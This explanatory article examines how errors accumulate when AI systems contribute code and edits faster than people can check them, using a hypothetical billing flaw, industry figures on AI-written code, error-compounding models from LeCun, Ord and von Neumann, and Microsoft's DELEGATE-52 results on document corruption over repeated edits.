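# How errors accumulate in systems built from many unchecked AI contributions

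## What it means for unchecked AI work to accumulate errors

Errors accumulate in a shared body of work when they enter it faster than people or tools find and remove them. Programmers, accountants and encyclopedia editors knew this problem long before AI. AI systems now write much of the code, documentation and analysis that some organisations run on, often faster than people can check it. Other AI systems then build on that output. A small mistake that nobody notices can remain for a long time and spread to many other pieces of work.

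A *contribution* is one piece of work that a person or an AI adds to a shared system: a code change, a document edit, an analysis, an encyclopedia entry. A *latent flaw* is an unnoticed error in a system. Latent flaws need not be subtle. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes one in librealsense, an Intel software project. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, replaced a number in a script with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script failed when it ran. A maintainer added the missing definition more than three weeks later.

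*Verification* is checking that a contribution does what it should. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed contributions that verification catches before anyone accepts them. Suppose AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, make 1,000 changes to a program in a month. Fifty contain a flaw and reviewers catch 40, so the detection rate is 80% and ten latent flaws enter the program. If users and maintainers remove ten older flaws in the same month, the stock of latent flaws stays level. If they remove only four, the stock grows by six, and this growth is called *accumulation*.

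The detection rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws went undetected. Researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find, or they can examine flaws that surfaced later and judge whether a given check would have stopped them. Both methods cover only flaws that someone planted or eventually discovered.

### A billing example

A hypothetical example shows how a hidden flaw can become part of a system. A company charges 25 cents an hour for a service, metered in half-hours, and its contracts require half a cent to be rounded up. An AI system writes the billing function using the built-in rounding of the programming language Python, which rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. A half-hour costs 12.5 cents, so the customer should pay 13 cents but is charged 12. An hour and a half costs 37.5 cents, which both rules round to 38. If customers' sessions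 are spread evenly over the possible lengths, one charge in four is a cent too low and the rest are correct.

Next, an AI system writes the manual from the code and describes the half-to-even rule it finds there as the intended behaviour. An AI system also writes a test, a small program that runs the function and compares the answer with an expected value. The expected value for a half-hour is 12 cents, taken from the manual. Finally, an AI system writes a revenue analysis that treats the invoice totals as the correct price of the usage. At four million charges a month, the company loses $10,000 a month, and anyone who looks for the cause will find a manual, a test and an analysis that all match the function.

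The error has also become harder to fix. A developer who reads the contract and corrects the function will make the test fail, and if the company automatically blocks changes that fail a test, it will block the correction.

### Adding up, passing on and growing

People use "accumulating errors" for several different processes, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Sometimes unrelated flaws add up. The billing company's software might also have a wrong date format in its export tool, a missing permission check on an administrator's page and a mislabelled axis in a usage chart. Separate contributions introduced these flaws, and none caused another. The number of such flaws rises with the number of contributions, and each repair removes only one.

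*Propagation* occurs when a flaw in one item passes into later work that uses that item as input. The manual, the test and the revenue analysis are wrong because the function was wrong, so one mistake produced four faulty items. Correcting the function does not correct the other three. Propagation also makes an error look better supported than it is. Someone who compares the manual with the code finds that they agree, and may not know that an AI system derived the manual from the code.

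Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to help build their successors, named this risk when it filed to go public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that models could replicate flaws in future models and that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers this possible but isn't evidence that it has happened.

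*Amplification* is propagation in which the later work is more wrong, or wrong in more places, than its input. For example, an AI agent might read the billing manual and apply its rounding rule to refunds and sales tax as well, which would put the flaw in three functions. Or an AI system writing the revenue analysis might compare metered usage with invoices and find the $10,000 gap. Because the manual describes the rounding as intended, the system could look for another cause and attribute the gap to customers disputing their charges. A one-cent error would then have led to a false claim about customers, which managers may act on.

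A flaw can pass from one item to the next without growing. The 12 cents in the test is exactly as wrong as the 12 cents in the function. A flaw can also fade. A $10,000 shortfall will usually vanish in a report that rounds revenue to the nearest million dollars. So even a high count of flaws in a company's code cannot by itself establish that flaws cause further flaws. Establishing that requires someone to trace a particular error from one item into the next and compare its size in both.

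### Why checking lags behind production

An AI system can write the billing function in minutes, but checking that it is correct takes much longer because the flaw isn't visible in the code alone. The code is valid Python, and half-to-even rounding is an accepted convention that some accountants prefer. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to know what the contracts promise and what the programs that use the result assume about it. Even when a change is a single line, the knowledge needed to check it is spread across the whole system.

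Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a similar pattern from a New Relic survey of leaders at US technology companies. AI-written code tends to work under clean, predictable conditions and fail in edge cases, during complex state changes, or when several operations run at once. A reviewer who scans a proposed change is unlikely to see these faults, which appear once real users are on the system. New Relic sells tools for monitoring running software, so it has an interest in the conclusion that review before release is not enough. The billing example suggests that the conclusion is still reasonable for some kinds of flaw.

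The more code AI produces, the harder it is for people to check all of it. Liu and colleagues point to a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) that Anthropic published. Its history lists Claude as the top contributor, with 3,957 commits, or recorded changes, and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks. They consider it unlikely that all AI-generated code receives a thorough human review at that pace. They infer this from the volume and did not observe how anyone reviewed the compiler. However, Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automating its own research and engineering, that "human code review has become a new bottleneck".

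Some checks are quick, though. A static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, can flag an error like the undefined constant in librealsense in seconds. Either nobody ran such a tool on that script or nobody acted on its warning. The lag comes partly from how hard verification is and partly from people skipping quick checks.

### What "unverified" covers

In the extreme case, nobody checks the work. A developer accepts an AI system's change without reading it, or an agent merges its own change into the shared code. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers tended to trust AI-generated code too much and accept it without proper validation.

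More often, someone does review the code but wrongly judges it by how well it reads. In the New Relic survey, most teams reported that they often ship AI-generated code to production without checking it line by line. Their leaders still rated it above code written by their own people, praising its clean structure, consistent style and few obvious bugs at submission. Help Net Security explains that the code clears review quickly because it reads well. A reviewer who judges by readability would approve the billing function without hesitation.

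The same survey found close to twice as many critical runtime problems from AI-generated code as from peer-reviewed human code. Much of the AI code apparently was not closely reviewed, so some of the difference may come from the lack of review rather than from who or what wrote the code.

Passing tests is stronger evidence of correctness than a pleasant style, but only for the cases tested. The billing function passes a test on a 90-minute session because both rounding rules give the same result, and it passes the AI-written test on a 30-minute session because the expected answer in that test is wrong. Review by a second AI system also helps, but less than it seems to if both systems run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

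Verification therefore always covers particular properties. Reviewers may check a change thoroughly for style and security without verifying its rounding. The detection rate also varies by type of error. A team may catch nearly every syntax error but hardly any misreadings of a contract, and a single rate for the whole team would hide that difference.

### How much code AI systems write

Companies publish figures for the share of their code that AI writes, and these figures have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts the share of Google's new code written by AI at 25% in October 2024. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in April 2026 that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Google does not seem to have published a newer percentage. In October 2026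 Pichai called the number "meaningless", saying that AI deeply influences every part of the code Google now touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, citing the company's share filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026.

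The two Anthropic numbers may not measure the same thing. The May figure counts lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. The filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and Anthropic concedes in the filing that outsiders have not independently verified several of its internal metrics. An earlier Anthropic figure was also disputed. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and about seven months later press articles reported him as claiming that Anthropic had reached that level. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted the claim. Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure leaves out.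 Google and Anthropic also both sell AI coding tools, so a high number serves as advertising.

Shares elsewhere were lower when last measured. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had put its share at about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in the journal *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on the code-hosting site GitHub. The *Science* figure is especially useful because it comes from outside the companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The share for the whole industry remains unmeasured, but GitHub's own data show rapid growth in activity on the site. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra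 4 million CPU* reports that GitHub recorded 7.4 billion commits in September 2026, against 1.4 billion in April, and that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change), up from 17% in March.

The number of errors that accumulate depends more on the volume of AI code than on its share of all code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Business Standard, citing the filing, reports a factor of more than 45 for the third quarter. The latter figure is an average, which a few very heavy users could pull up. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code is now roughly as good as their colleagues'. Even if they are right, at the same flaw and detection rates, eight times as much code leaves eight times as many latent flaws.

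None of these figures measures unreviewed code. Google says engineers approved the code in its 75% figure, although approval can mean anything from a close reading to a glance. At Anthropic, engineers direct and review the work, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic ran that reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is a useful estimate of the detection rate for bugs that got past the checks in place at the time and caused visible trouble, but it doesn't show how well the reviewer catches flaws that never caused an incident.

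Google also saw encouraging results in the four weeks after it launched Gemini 4 Argon, a new model its engineers use for coding. They submitted 30% more changes and reversed about a third fewer, according to Pichai in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. But four weeks is a short time, and engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. The count of reversals would miss the billing function, because it runs without an error message and nobody has a reason to reverse it.

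## When errors grow and when they die out: the arithmetic

Suppose an AI agent needs 100 steps to finish a task and has a 99% chance of getting each step right. If a single wrong step ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, the probability of getting all n steps right is p^n, where p is the probability of getting each one right. Over 1,000 steps, the same agent would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would complete the 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

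The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every error is fatal and that nobody corrects any. Relaxing any one of these assumptions can change the answer a lot. If only one error in five spoils the result, the 100-step agent succeeds 82% of the time. If a check after each step finds and fixes nine errors in ten, the agent succeeds 90% of the time. Errors are not independent when, for example, some tasks are harder than others. If the agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, its average error rate is still 1% a step, but it succeeds on 57% of its tasks because the errors are concentrated in the hard ones.

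### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the formula is an argument against language models. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 Harvard lecture from his time at Meta, Yann LeCun pictured all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. LeCun concluded that errors diverge exponentially and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated at New York University in September 2025 that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

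In a thread reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem entirely. This is true, but how much the problem matters depends on the size of e. The chance of a correct answer falls to one half after about 0.69/e tokens. With one error in 10,000 tokens, that is about 6,900 tokens, and each tenfold cut in e makes this length ten times greater. Exponential decay rules out reliable answers of unlimited length, but people only need answers of limited length.

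Other replies concern the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems where a verifier guides the model. If a formula that allows recovery fits such systems better, LeCun's formula does not describe them.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that later tokens cannot undo an error. It scores an output by its distance from a reference answer and assumes that extending both texts never brings them closer together. This is reasonable if the goal is to match a fixed text, but it poorly describes a model that gets a sum wrong and then corrects it, since the user only needs the final figure. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun in a 2024 interview whether generation could correct itself.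 According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun acknowledged in that interview that independence is a strong assumption.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful because a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that LeCun's formula is accurate only when errors are independent, and cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence. In some versions of LeCun's argument, a mistake makes the text unlike anything the model saw in training, and further mistakes follow. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* accepted that the text becomes unfamiliar but denied that it must then be incoherent or false.

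Reading its own output can also make a model less accurate. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two language models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote the whole number themselves, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that a wrong beginning may act as a cue for the model to continue in the same way. The replies therefore weaken LeCun's conclusion, but they don't show that errors in long answers are harmless. Researchers have to measure how quickly success falls with length.

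### Ord's half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran AI agents on 170 tasks, including software engineering and cybersecurity, and measured each task's length by how long people took to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports each agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds in half of its attempts.

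In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of the results: an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Statisticians call the chance of failing at the next moment, given success so far, the *hazard rate*. A constant hazard rate is the continuous form of the p^n model, and it gives each agent a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

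This pattern would arise if each task consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that the tasks had this structure and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He did not claim that the hazard was exactly constant or that the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

The half-life model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be more reliable. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about one 700th. METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a larger gap than the model predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord considered this difference from the prediction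 to be within the margin of error.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, which under a constant hazard implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. This may be because people are better at correcting failed subtasks, but Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

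Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for shape. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1, falls during the task if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. A shape below 1 predicts more success on very long tasks than the half-life model does, and less on short ones. At a shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. METR's own curve fits about equally well but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord calls the horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

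Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves cannot establish that the hazard falls within a task, as it might if agents repaired their mistakes as they went. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, so the pooled success rate falls slowly even if the hazard is constant within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53, as if the hazard were falling.

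Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to distinguish between the two explanations. If an agent succeeds half the time on a set of equally hard tasks, two runs will both succeed on a quarter of them. If it instead always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, two runs will both succeed on half. The more the runs agree, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty, and the more those differences explain the slow decline of the pooled curve.

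METR's data do not yet settle whether an AI agent's errors compound within a task. None of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence showed a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's older data release, the estimates indicated a rising hazard, which is what compounding errors would produce. In the newer release, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. Zhao also has to assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. If longer tasks are instead harder per minute for AI agents, the data would look the same. AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code for the paper, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results.

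### The stock of latent flaws

A shared codebase can keep running with thousands of flaws in it, whereas a task ends in success or failure. For a codebase, the useful quantity is therefore the number of latent flaws at a given time.

Suppose that people and AI systems make N contributions a month, that a share e of them are flawed, and that a share d of the flawed ones are detected. Then N·e·(1−d) latent flaws enter each month. If users and maintainers find and repair a share r of the existing latent flaws each month, the stock stops changing when repairs equal arrivals, at N·e·(1−d)/r latent flaws.

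A careful team, for example, makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 5% are flawed. It catches 60% of the flawed changes and repairs 10% of its latent flaws each month. Twenty flaws get through each month, and the stock of latent flaws settles at 200. A hurried team has the same flaw and repair rates but makes 3,000 changes a month and catches only 30% of the flawed ones. Each month 105 flaws get through, and the stock settles at 1,050, which is more than five times the careful team's stock for three times the output. These numbers, like the others below, are illustrative.

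The stock moves toward its new level gradually, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each month. A careful team that adopted the hurried team's practices would have about 810 latent flaws after a year, and the number would still be rising, so its managers could easily judge the new practices too early.

The careful team would have to raise its detection rate from 60% to 87% to triple its output without adding to its stock of flaws. An eightfold increase, like the one Anthropic reported in the amount of code its typical engineer merges, would require a rate of 95%.

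In this model the stock of flaws always levels off, because repairs rise with the number of flaws. That is plausible if users report the flaws they run into, since twice as many flaws should produce about twice as many reports. But if the hurried team has time for only 20 repairs a month, its stock will keep growing by 85 flaws a month.

Some flaws are also repaired much more slowly than others, which a single repair rate doesn't show. Suppose that 18 of the careful team's 20 new flaws each month cause visible trouble, and the team repairs 20% of such flaws a month. The other two resemble the billing error, and the team finds and repairs only 1% of those a month. The stock would eventually contain 90 visible flaws and 200 hidden ones, so more than two-thirds of the remaining flaws would be hidden, even though only a tenth of new flaws are.

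### When flaws cause more flaws

So far the flaw rate has stayed fixed. With propagation, it rises with the stock of latent flaws, because contributions that use flawed work as input are more likely to be wrong. A simple way to model this is to let each latent flaw raise the flaw rate of new work by a small amount k. With k = 0.0001, every 100 latent flaws add one percentage point.

Each existing flaw then causes N·k·(1−d) new latent flaws a month, which is 0.04 for the careful team. At a repair rate of 10%, a flaw lasts ten months on average, so it causes 0.4 further flaws. Those cause 0.16 more, and the chain eventually dies out. The stock settles at N·e·(1−d)/(r − N·k·(1−d)), which is about 333 flaws instead of 200.

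For the hurried team, each flaw causes 0.21 new ones a month and 2.1 over its lifetime, so the stock of flaws grows without limit. This happens whenever N·k·(1−d) exceeds r. In the same way, an epidemic spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average.

| Changes a month | Detection rate | Settled stock without feedback | Settled stock with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 200 | 333 |
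| 2,000 | 60% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 600 | Never settles |
| 3,000 | 30% | 1,050 | Never settles |

Higher volume alone can therefore push a team over the threshold, even if its reviewers remain as good as before. The original flaw rate e does not affect the threshold. An AI model that made fewer new mistakes would leave the careful team with a smaller stock of flaws. The hurried team's stock would grow more slowly, but it would still never level off.

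The linear relation between stock and flaw rate holds only while the flaw rate is small. If the careful team, with its 333 latent flaws, adopted the hurried team's practices, the model would predict about 3,550 flaws and a flaw rate of 40% after a year. The predicted flaw rate would pass 100%, which is impossible, before the end of the second year. Even if every contribution were flawed, only 2,100 flaws would get through each month, and the stock would level off at 21,000. In practice, growth "without limit" means that the stock climbs to a far higher level, and a real team would probably notice the growth and change its practices before then.

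The value of k is especially uncertain. It probably depends more on the density of flaws than on their number, since an agent that changes one file reads only a small part of the system. If a codebase doubles in size and its flaws double in number, a typical contribution encounters as many flaws as before, and a model with a fixed k will overstate the danger. Studies of how documents degrade over repeated AI edits can show how strongly errors carry over, but k for a shared codebase may be quite different.

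*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes similar feedback within a single chain of reasoning. If each error adds c to the error rate of later steps, a base error rate q grows to about q(1+c)^(t−1) by step t. With q and c both at 1%, the error rate reaches 2.7% at step 100, and the expected number of errors over the chain is 1.7, instead of 1 without feedback. The chance of a flawless chain is still 37%, because the feedback begins only after the first error. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

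### Von Neumann's threshold

Engineers faced a version of this problem when they built the first computers out of unreliable parts. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how a long calculation could come out right if every part sometimes fails. He began with a circuit that stores a single yes or no. If the stored value has a 1% chance of flipping on each cycle, then after 300 cycles it is hardly more reliable than a coin toss, with a 50.1% chance of being right.

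His remedy was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and send their outputs to a *majority organ*, a component that passes on the answer given by at least two of them. If each copy is wrong with probability x, and the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. For x = 5%, this is 0.7%.

The majority organ, which takes the vote, can fail too. If it fails 1% of the time, the answer after the vote is wrong 1.7% of the time. A second vote among three such answers lowers the error rate to 1.1%, and further rounds keep it just above 1%. The rate cannot fall below 1%, because the output is never more reliable than the majority organ that produces it.

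If the components are too unreliable, voting raises the error rate. With majority organs that fail 20% of the time, an error rate of 5% becomes 20% after one vote, 26% after two and 30% after three, and it keeps rising towards 50%. Repeated votes hold the error rate at a stable level under 50% if the organs fail less than one time in six, but above that threshold the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss.

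The one-in-six limit applies when the three inputs to a vote should always agree. A whole computer also has to combine different signals, and von Neumann's general proof required each part to fail less than 0.73% of the time. His method was also impractical because the number of parts tripled with every step in the calculation, growing by a factor of about 2 × 10^76 for a calculation 160 steps deep.

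He therefore worked out another design, *multiplexing*, in which a bundle of wires carries each signal and extra components keep restoring agreement within the bundle. This works if each part fails less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in fewer than one in a billion. In one of his examples, making the bundles 25% larger made the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

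Von Neumann thus showed that a long process can survive a small error rate at each step if something keeps restoring the correct state along the way. A single check at the end would not do this. Gács (1986) later kept this requirement, writing that information stored during a computation decays and "must be actively maintained". But the limits are demanding. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

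The result also depends on the copies failing independently. If three copies with a 5% error rate always fail together, the vote removes none of their errors and the majority organ adds its own, so the error rate rises to 5.9%. If the copies share only a fifth of their errors, the rate after the vote is 2.4%, compared with 1.7% for independent copies. Adding more copies would not remove the shared errors.

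With this condition in mind, von Neumann shuffled the wires between stages of his multiplexed designs, so that wires carrying copies of the same error do not meet in the same vote. He warned that when a component's output feeds back into it, a machine may retain errors and perpetuate them. He also called it unrealistic to assume, as his proofs do, that each part fails at a constant rate regardless of its history.

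The independence condition is hard to meet in AI work. Three reviewers that run on the same model can outvote one reviewer's chance slip, but if the model misreads a contract the same way every time, all three will approve the same mistake. The more closely their errors coincide, the less protection they provide compared with three independent reviewers. Voting also requires comparable answers. Two correct programs may have no line in common, so a team can usually vote on whether a change is flawed but not on the code itself.

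Even different models can make the same error if they work from the same faulty source. In the billing example, three different models could have written the manual, the test and the revenue analysis, and all three items would still have supported the wrong rounding rule.

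## Errors passed along a chain of AI steps

Errors die out or grow depending on how much damage each step does and whether damaged work makes the next step worse. Researchers can study both by having an AI system edit a document many times and checking the result against the original for content that should still be there.

### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test of this kind built at Microsoft Research. The test has 310 work environments made from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. Each environment has a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks do not require.

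Scoring an edit normally requires someone to write a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with an instruction that reverses it. In one environment, a model splits the ledger of a non-profit organisation into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger has the same content as the first. Ten consecutive round trips make 20 interactions. The model starts each interaction in a new session with the document the previous interaction produced, and nobody checks the document in between.

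The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them with those in the original. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not. General-purpose measures were poor substitutes for these programs. When the original and the final document had similar lengths, even GPT 5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

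All 19 models tested damaged the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most content, 80.9% after 20 interactions. Claude 4.6 Opus kept 73.1% and GPT 5.4 kept 71.5%. The average over all models was about 50%, and GPT 4o kept only 14.7%. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for unsupervised work in a field if it keeps at least 98%. Seventeen models reached that level in Python, the only field where most did so. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields.

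In these runs, the models wrote out every changed file in full, which gave them many chances to alter passages they should have left alone. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four OpenAI models, this time giving them tools to read and write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools, by 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2, which made 39% to 45% of their edits by running code alone, lost about 3 points. GPT 5.1 and GPT 4.1, which made 10% to 15% of their edits this way, lost 8 or 9 points. This suggests that tools do less harm when a model uses code to edit a file instead of retyping it, but four models are too few to establish the cause.

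Damage was greater in longer documents. In a separate test in five fields, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of documents with about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Most of the damage came from a few bad round trips. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures made up 81% of all the drops in GPT 5.4's runs and 86% in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had had at least one, so the average score of 71.5% combines many nearly intact documents with some badly damaged ones.

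A large failure should be easier to catch than a scattering of small ones if someone compares the two versions. The type of damage also affects how easy it is to catch. The weakest models mostly deleted material, which makes a document visibly shorter. With the two Claude models, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. A reader who sees a complete ledger with plausible amounts has little reason to suspect an error.

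### Whether the damage compounds

If every round trip preserved the same share p of the remaining content, p^n would be left after n round trips. The first round trip gives an estimate of p. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip, which implies 0.968^10, or about 72%, after ten. It actually kept 80.9%, and the other models also kept more than the formula implies.

| Model | Kept after one round trip | Geometric prediction after ten | Measured after ten |
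|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | under 0.1% | 14.7% |

The gap between the predicted and measured results grows in longer runs. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept losing content, but more slowly, and ended with 58.7% of it, compared with the geometric prediction of 5%.

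One likely reason is that some documents are easier than others. Suppose that GPT 5.4 did no damage to two-thirds of the documents and lost 17.1% of what was left of the others on every round trip. The average would be 94.3% after one round trip, exactly as measured, and 71.8% after ten, close to the measured 71.5%. Other mixtures would fit as well, so the true split remains unknown. But as with Zhao's simulated tasks, the average can fall more slowly over time even if every document the model damages keeps losing the same proportion of what is left.

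The critical failures support this explanation. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure on the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. If each later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55% did. Among runs with no critical failure so far, the risk was 8% to 14% on each of the first six round trips and 2% to 6% on each of the last four. The runs still without a critical failure late in the test were probably the easier ones.

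The models were also often repeating edits. Most environments have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips reuse earlier ones. In a side experiment, the researchers had models repeat a single edit ten times. GPT 5.4 lost 6 points on the first round trip and only about 7 more over the next nine, ending at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when it cycled through different edits on the same documents. If a model drops a ledger's comments when it splits the file, the next split has no comments left to drop. Under geometric decay, each step damages the same share of what remains, but if the fragile parts go first, that share shrinks and the loss slows further. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different edits in every environment would have produced lower scores, so the table probably makes the slowdown look stronger than it would be in varied work.

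The score occasionally recovered. The drops in GPT 5.4's runs add up to 32.7 points on average, but the net loss was 28.5, so the score rose by about 4 points in other round trips.

Amplification is still possible. GPT 5 and the smaller model GPT OSS 120B lost content slightly faster than the geometric prediction over the first three round trips, as they would if damaged documents were harder to edit. A few steps also became impossible because an earlier error had removed the material they were supposed to change. An AI judge put about 8% of the steps behind the very lowest scores in this category.

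Laban and colleagues describe the effect of document size as snowballing. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten, but losing another 0.7 points on every round trip would have added up to 7. The harm from irrelevant files also grew more slowly than a constant loss per round trip would, from about 1 point to 6 on average across four models. Damage accumulated in both cases, but this could have happened without one error causing another.

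### How far the result applies to ordinary work

The paper prompted a debate about whether people can rely on AI systems at work, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responded by listing what the paper does not show. DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with little human involvement, and it measures whether content survives, not whether a task gets done or the user is satisfied. The tools in the experiment were basic, and Microsoft says that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the note gives no measurements of how much these safeguards help.

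The design has other limits. The scores may understate how well models do in ordinary use, because few people ask for 20 successive reorganisations of the same document, and edits that restructure a whole file did more damage than local changes to text. Some scores are probably too high for a different reason. An AI judge found that models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. The method also cannot show which half of a round trip caused an error.

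The newest models in the test date from March 2026, and results for any later models do not seem to have been published. Those models may well do better, since GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o and kept almost five times as much content. *WordEval* (2026), a newer, related benchmark, tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word documents made for the purpose. Many had trouble with single operations, and even the best scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document, so combining edits is still a separate difficulty. But *WordEval* has no long chain of edits, so it does not show how much content a current system would lose over 20 interactions.

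### Models that read their own mistakes

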